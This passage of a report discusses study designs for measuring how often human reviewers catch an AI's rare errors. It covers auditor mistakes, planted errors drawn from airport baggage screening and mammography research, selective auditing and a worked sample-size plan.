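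The organization also has to avoid judging changes with the same audit that prompted them. If managers rewrite the review guidelines to cover the escaped errors and then test the new guidelines on those errors, the guidelines will seem better than they are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a fresh sample each time, which multiplies the cost for an organization that keeps improving its process.

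### When the auditor is wrong

Both these sampling methods assume that auditors make no mistakes, although Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend one of their results to auditors who miss some errors. An auditor's rare mistakes matter more as errors in the outputs become rarer, as do those of the AI models that graded GPT-5.2's answers.

Suppose 0.05 percent of accepted outputs are wrong, and the auditor identifies all of them but also marks 0.1 percent of the correct outputs as wrong. In 100,000 accepted outputs, the auditor reports 50 real errors and about 100 false ones, so about two-thirds of the reported errors are correct outputs.

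This distorts the catch rate by an amount that depends on the AI's accuracy. The next table assumes that reviewers always catch exactly half of the AI's errors in 100,000 outputs and flag nothing else, and that the same auditor examines everything they accept.

| AI accuracy | Errors that really escaped | Correct outputs wrongly condemned | Measured catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,000 | 90 | 50% |
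| 99% | 500 | 99 | 45% |
| 99.9% | 50 | 100 | 25% |
| 99.99% | 5 | 100 | 5% |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, but the measurements would make them look more careless as the AI improves. A researcher could mistake the auditor's errors for automation bias. The mistake would be harder to spot because the steady decline in the measured catch rate would look much like the logarithmic trend in the airport game.

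To remove false alarms, other auditors can re-examine every output that was marked wrong. This takes little work, since there are only 150 such outputs in the example with 0.05 percent errors. Mohl and colleagues count a fault only after several graders confirm it. They warn that without this step, they could not establish a fault rate lower than the graders' false-alarm rate. A second review helps less if both auditors make the same mistake, for example because they consult the same outdated source.

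Organizations could also measure how often an auditor marks correct outputs as wrong, but the rule of three applies here too. To show that this rate is below 0.01 percent, the auditor would have to review about 30,000 outputs known to be correct without marking any as wrong.

Auditors also miss errors, which inflates the measured catch rate. If the auditor in the earlier example overlooked one in five of the 70 escaped errors, the measured rate would be about 35 percent instead of 30. This distortion is much smaller than the one false condemnations can cause. It could grow, however, because the prevalence effect may apply to auditors too, and errors are even rarer among the accepted outputs than among those the reviewers saw.

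## Which study designs need fewer outputs, and what does each distort?

An organization can plant known errors, called seeded errors, among its AI's real outputs and record which ones reviewers catch, instead of waiting for the AI to make 96 mistakes. The organization chooses how common the errors are, and nobody has to audit the accepted outputs to find the planted errors that reviewers missed.

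Airports have long measured baggage screeners this way. Threat image projection software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scans of 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags. A screener who reports the item learns at once that it was planted and inspects the bag again without it. The software records every hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

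### Planted weapons in airport X-rays

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. Planted images appeared in 2.9 percent of bags. They split each screener's images into two random halves and measured how well the scores on the two halves matched. Psychologists call this the score's reliability, which is unrelated to the reliability of an automated aid. A value of 0.7 means that 70 percent of the variation between screeners' scores comes from real differences between them and the rest from chance.

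About 100 planted images per screener gave a value of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. When 2.9 percent of bags contain a planted image, a screener sees 100 of them in about 3,400 bags. If planted images were as rare as the errors of a 99.9 percent accurate AI, a screener would have to check 100,000 bags to see 100.

Decisions about individuals call for a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images over the eight half-year periods. The number of images needed to reach 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, because scores had risen so close to the maximum that screeners differed less. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognize the planted images, and the data can't distinguish these explanations.

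These results also give a value for ρ, the measure of clustering in the sample-size calculations. A score that reaches a reliability of 0.7 after 100 images implies a ρ of about 0.02, a tenth of the value assumed in the earlier example. At that value, eight reviewers who each see 12 errors provide as much information as 79 independent errors, instead of 30. But airports select, train and certify their screeners and retrain the weakest, so people who check an AI's writing probably differ from one another more than screeners do.

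Buser and colleagues tested whether screeners with higher planted-image scores also find more real prohibited items. They compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry such items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item 79 percent of the time. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had about 1.46 times the odds of finding it, equivalent to a detection rate of about 85 percent instead of 79 percent. The relation is modest but clear, whereas an earlier study by other researchers found a correlation in one data set and none in another.

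Screeners caught a larger share of planted items than of real threats, and Buser and colleagues warn that someone who catches 90 percent of planted items should not be expected to catch 90 percent of real ones.

### Errors that look planted

One possible reason is that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their airport. They judged that 24 percent contained visible flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26 percent showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems.

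The flaws affected the results far less than the choice of bag did. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same images to 83 other screeners. Items that lay at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to spot, but items that passed through other objects were not. The researchers estimate that without the misaligned items, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 percent instead of 11.7 percent. Leaving out simple, uncluttered bags, which a terrorist would presumably avoid, lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

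Researchers who plant errors in an AI's output must choose how hard to make them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29 percent of the planted errors when the rating was off by two points, 41 percent at three points and 55 percent at four. The overall catch rate of 44 percent therefore depends on the mix of error sizes the researchers chose. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they had recognized a problem with the AI's, so the rate would presumably have been lower if a "catch" had meant correcting the error.

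Omissions may be especially hard to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers on them. The best reviewer caught 71. All seven errors that every reviewer missed were deletions of information. Those reviewers were AI systems, but in the automation experiments people also overlooked a system's misses more often than its false alarms. An organization that plants only wrong figures would not learn whether its reviewers notice missing warnings.

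A planted error may also clash with the text around it. If someone changes one figure in a finished report, the table's total no longer adds up. When an AI makes the mistake itself, it often writes the rest of the report to match. Planting the AI's own past mistakes avoids this problem, but favours mistakes that somebody has already found.

### Planting makes the AI look worse

Even perfectly realistic planted errors have a more basic drawback because they change how often the reviewer encounters an error. The table shows this effect for a 99.9 percent accurate AI.

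| Share of outputs with a planted error | Outputs needed for 96 planted errors | Share of outputs that are wrong | Compared with the real error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,200 | 3.1% | 31 times as high |
| 1% | 9,600 | 1.1% | 11 times as high |
| 0.3% | 32,000 | 0.4% | 4 times as high |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 0.2% | Twice as high |

At a 3 percent error rate, the study needs a thirtieth of the outputs it would need at 0.1 percent, but it measures how well people check an AI that is about 97 percent accurate. On the logistic curve from the earlier invented example, reviewers would catch 66 percent of errors at the 3 percent rate and only 34 percent at 0.1 percent. An organization that planted errors for a month, measured 66 percent and then stopped planting would think its reviewers were catching almost twice the share of errors that they actually were.

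*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), the mammography study described earlier, kept this distortion small by planting cases slowly. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, under invented patient names. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from 0.3 percent to about 1 percent. None of the radiologists reported recognizing a planted case. But nine months of planting yielded only 50 cancers, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the 30 percent miss rate in the clinic runs from about 19 to 44 percent.

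### Planting as a remedy

If reviewers catch more errors because errors seem common, an organization may want to keep planting errors. As long as it does and reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones, the measured catch rate applies to the real errors too. On the same invented curve, planting errors in 3 percent of 10,000 outputs would raise the number of real errors caught from about three to between six and seven. Reviewing the 300 outputs with planted errors would take two and a half hours at 30 seconds each.

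The field experiment by Epping and colleagues tested a version of this with 290 people who labelled images of blood cells on a commercial platform. A third of the images had known answers, and people learned after each of those whether they had been right. The rest were unlabelled, and 20 percent of them showed cancerous cells. Among the feedback images, the share showing cancerous cells was 20 percent for some people and 50 percent for others.

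When 20 percent of the labelled images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed about 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images and wrongly flagged 10 to 15 percent of the healthy ones. When 50 percent did, they missed fewer and wrongly flagged more, which made the two kinds of error much more balanced. This change raised the overall share of cancerous cells a person saw only from 20 to 30 percent. The experiment did not test targets nearly as rare as one in a thousand.

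Epping and colleagues also used the known images to correct the answers afterwards. Some people gave a probability instead of a yes or no. The researchers averaged nine people's probabilities for each image and adjusted the averages with a formula fitted to the known images. In the group with 20 percent cancerous feedback images, this reduced misses to about 9 percent, with false alarms at about 3 percent. Researchers can therefore use planted items to detect a bias and correct it by calculation, without changing how people look at the images.

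Planting extra targets usually increases false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested two ways of searching simulated scans, 4 percent of which contained a target. Either two people examined each scan, or one person did and also saw many planted targets, which raised the share of scans with a target to 44 percent. People found more of the real targets when others were planted, but in the more realistic of the two experiments, false alarms almost tripled and the ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

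Earlier experiments show limits to what planting errors can do. Adding common targets made people better at finding a rare one only if both were of the same kind. A frequent tool helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44 percent of the pictures did not help them find a rare gun. By analogy, planting spelling mistakes would not make a pharmacist better at noticing wrong doses. The benefit of a burst of common targets also faded within a few dozen pictures, so planting has to be continuous.

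Planting errors creates two risks. Buser and colleagues note that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the software tells them nothing was planted in it. Planted errors that reviewers miss can also reach customers unless someone removes them. If reviewers miss 100 of 300 planted errors and removal fails for 2 percent of those, two errors that the AI never made reach customers.

### Testing skill separately from vigilance

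*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes a separate test in which reviewers look for planted errors with and without the automated checker. The test also includes correct outputs, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. It measures sensitivity only to the kinds of error the organization plants.

The paper's model predicts how well people and a checker should do together. If they pick up independent evidence,

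combined sensitivity² = people's sensitivity² + checker's sensitivity²

Suppose reviewers alone catch 50 percent of errors, the checker alone catches 80 percent, and each wrongly flags 5 percent of correct outputs. Their sensitivities are then about 1.6 and 2.5, and the combined sensitivity is 3.0. Reviewers who combined their own evidence perfectly with the checker's would catch 91 percent of errors at the same false-alarm rate. If they catch only 80 percent, they have added nothing to the checker, either because they notice the same things or because they defer to it. Repeating the test on new cases from current work can also reveal that the checker has become worse.

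With 100 errors and 100 correct outputs, the standard error of the measured sensitivity is about 0.25. For the reviewers in the example, working alone, this gives a range of catch rates from about 31 to 69 percent at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Using 400 correct outputs instead narrows the range to 38 to 62 percent.

Half the items in such a test may be errors, so it shows what people can do when they expect errors rather than what they do on an ordinary day. This distorts the catch rate more than sensitivity, which rarity did not reliably change in visual search. But people taking a test probably open more sources than usual, which would raise their sensitivity. An organization could therefore plant the same errors in the test and, sparingly, in daily work, as Evans and colleagues did with cancers. The difference between the two catch rates would roughly measure lost vigilance.

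### One failure each for many people

Showing each person only one error avoids clustering and can also reduce the number of outputs a study needs. If 388 people each see one error after 50 correct outputs, they review about 20,000 outputs in total. An AI that is 99.9 percent accurate would have to produce about 388,000 outputs to make 388 errors on its own.

Showing the error early reduces the number of outputs each person must review. Only about 5 percent of people reviewing a 99.9 percent accurate AI would meet an error within the first 50 outputs, and half would review almost 700 before meeting one. The experiment therefore tests reviewers before they have seen enough outputs to be very confident in the AI. An experimenter could check how much this matters by placing the error after 50 outputs for some people, after 200 for others and after 700 for the rest. If the catch rate were still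 falling between 200 and 700, the usual short session would overestimate how often reviewers catch errors.

When an experiment includes only one failure, the result also depends heavily on which error the experimenter chooses. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, pooled 26 simulator studies because a study of surprises often yields only one observation per pilot. Some tested whether pilots noticed faulty instructions from air traffic control. When the instructions came only by datalink, as written messages, pilots missed 54 percent of the impossible ones, such as an order to climb to an altitude below the aircraft's own, and 85 percent of those that were possible but inappropriate, such as turning onto an occupied taxiway.

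### Auditing where errors are likely

Some designs look for the AI's own errors where they are most likely to be, instead of adding errors. In the earlier example, reviewers accept 99,900 outputs that contain 70 errors. Suppose the AI gives a confidence score for each output, and the 5,000 accepted outputs with the lowest scores contain 56 of the 70 errors. An auditor who examines all 5,000, plus a random 5,000 of the other 94,900, reads 10,000 outputs. Each error found in the random group counts as about 19, because the auditor reads about one in 19 of those outputs.

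The standard error of the estimated number of escaped errors is then about 16, compared with 25 for a plain random sample of 10,000. A plain random sample would need about 21,700 outputs to be as precise.

The estimate can still be misleading. Fourteen errors remain among the outputs that the AI was confident about, and there is a 47 percent chance that the random sample of 5,000 includes none of them. The auditor would then report 56 escaped errors instead of 70 and have no sign that any were missing. If the sample included one of the fourteen, the estimate would be 75. This problem shrinks as the confidence scores improve, but the method fails if the AI is confident about its errors.

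*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a self-adjusting rule. The auditor examines every output with a score below a threshold and spot-checks the rest with a small fixed probability. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold sharply, because it stands for many others the auditor did not see. An error found among the outputs below the threshold lowers the threshold slightly. In the long run, the share of the AI's errors that nobody audits stays close to a target, such as 10 percent, even if the AI changes over time.

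The guarantee depends on the number of errors. The gap between the actual share and the target is at most

(1/step size + 1/spot-check probability) / number of errors

With a step size of 0.01 and spot checks on 5 percent of outputs, it takes 1,200 errors to guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points. An AI that is 90 percent accurate makes that many errors in 12,000 outputs, and one that is 99.9 percent accurate makes them in 1.2 million. These figures are for the worst case, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may be weak when errors are rare, and they propose a different measure of error for that situation. They also assume that the auditor is always right.

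### Covert tests and long observation

In a covert test, the error arrives the way a real one would. When testers carried weapons through the airport checkpoint, the X-ray images had no digital flaws, and the test covered the whole procedure, including searches by hand. An insurer could similarly send its own AI a doctored claim that the AI is known to misread, and see whether the reviewer corrects the result. Claims that the AI misreads are hard to find if it rarely makes mistakes.

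Covert tests are also scarce. Buser and colleagues had an average of 2.5 tests per screener over four years, compared with 1,072 planted images within half a year of each test. The testers also decide how hard to make the tests. In the researchers' model, a screener with an average score finds a hidden gun 82 percent of the time in the easiest tests, 61 percent in harder ones and 35 percent in the hardest. Hindsight may explain part of that spread, because the airport's staff reviewed the difficulty ratings after they knew the result.

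A long observational study of people at their jobs requires no extra reviewing, because they would review the outputs anyway. Twenty reviewers who each handle 200 outputs a day review a million in a year of 250 working days, and an AI that is 99.9 percent accurate makes about 1,000 errors in a million outputs. The expensive part of the study is finding the errors that the reviewers missed.

A study can audit fewer outputs by waiting for missed errors to cause trouble, but hindsight distorts this design too. According to Evans and colleagues, estimates of the share of cancers missed on earlier mammograms range from 10 to 35 percent, depending partly on whether the doctors re-examining the mammograms know that the woman was later diagnosed.

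Long studies can also be distorted when participants choose how long to work. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a four-month field study in which screeners could inspect images for up to an hour instead of the usual 20 minutes. Detection declined during a session only when screeners had many images to inspect per minute. But they could stop whenever they felt tired, so those still working near the end of the hour were the ones who felt able to continue. An organization that compares its reviewers' first and hundredth outputs of the day would have the same problem if tired reviewers went home before the hundredth.

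### A worked design

Suppose an organization wants to know how its reviewers' catch rate changes as an AI becomes more accurate. It assigns people at random to four groups, in which 10, 3, 1 or 0.3 percent of outputs are wrong. Everyone reviews 1,000 outputs, which takes a little over eight hours at 30 seconds each.

The organization first audits a single bank of 1,000 outputs and corrects any errors, because a 99.9 percent accurate AI would otherwise leave about one unplanned error in the bank, a third as many as the 0.3 percent group is supposed to see. It then collects 100 real mistakes the AI has made. People in the 10 percent group see all 100, and people in the other groups see a random selection, so that every group faces the same mixture of easy and hard errors.

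As calculated earlier, detecting a difference between catch rates of 50 and 60 percent takes about 388 independent errors per group. The table shows how many people that requires.

| Error rate | Errors per person | People needed before allowing for clustering | If ρ is 0.02 | If ρ is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 4 | 12 | 81 |
| 3% | 30 | 13 | 21 | 88 |
| 1% | 10 | 39 | 46 | 109 |
| 0.3% | 3 | 130 | 135 | 182 |
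| Total | | 186 | 214 | 460 |

Clustering hardly affects the 0.3 percent group, where each person sees only three errors, but it can raise the number needed in the 10 percent group twentyfold. A prudent plan would include 460 people, who would spend about 3,800 hours reviewing in total.

The organization then fits a logistic curve to the four catch rates, with a separate starting level for each person. The slope shows how much the odds of catching an error change with each tenfold drop in the error rate. If people followed the logistic curve from the invented example, the groups would catch about 75, 66, 56 and 44 percent of errors, and the odds would fall by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold drop. The forecast catch rate at an error rate of 0.1 percent would be 34 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 28 to 40.

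That interval is valid only if the curve keeps its shape below 0.3 percent, so the organization needs a fifth group to test that assumption. Each person in this group reviews 1,000 outputs with one error at a random position. If the true catch rate levelled off at 44 percent, a group of 388 people would have about a three-in-four chance of showing that the forecast was wrong. Sixty people would be enough to detect a drop to 10 percent, which might happen if most reviewers stopped checking.

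Even the smaller group allows a second test, because the organization can record how often people open the source on all 1,000 outputs. If individual reviewers' rates have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, 60 people are enough to estimate the average rate to within about 6 points. Multiplying that average by the share of errors that people in the other groups recognized once they had opened the source gives another estimate of the catch rate. That estimate would be too low if people tend to open the source when something looks suspicious.

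Reviewers also need time to adjust to the error rate. In a laboratory experiment in Buser's thesis, 71 professional screeners knew in advance whether 12.5 or 50 percent of the images would contain a prohibited item, but their willingness to report one still shifted during the first 20 minutes before settling. People in the 0.3 percent group might need much longer, because they would meet their first error after about 250 outputs on average. The organization should compare the catch rates in the first and second halves of the session. If the rate is still falling in the second half, 1,000 outputs are too few.

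To see what happens over months, the organization could run the last group inside its ordinary work. If 20 reviewers each handle 200 outputs a day, planting one error per 1,000 outputs would add four errors a day, so it would take 97 working days to plant 388. The planted errors would make the AI seem 99.8 percent accurate to the reviewers instead of 99.9 percent.
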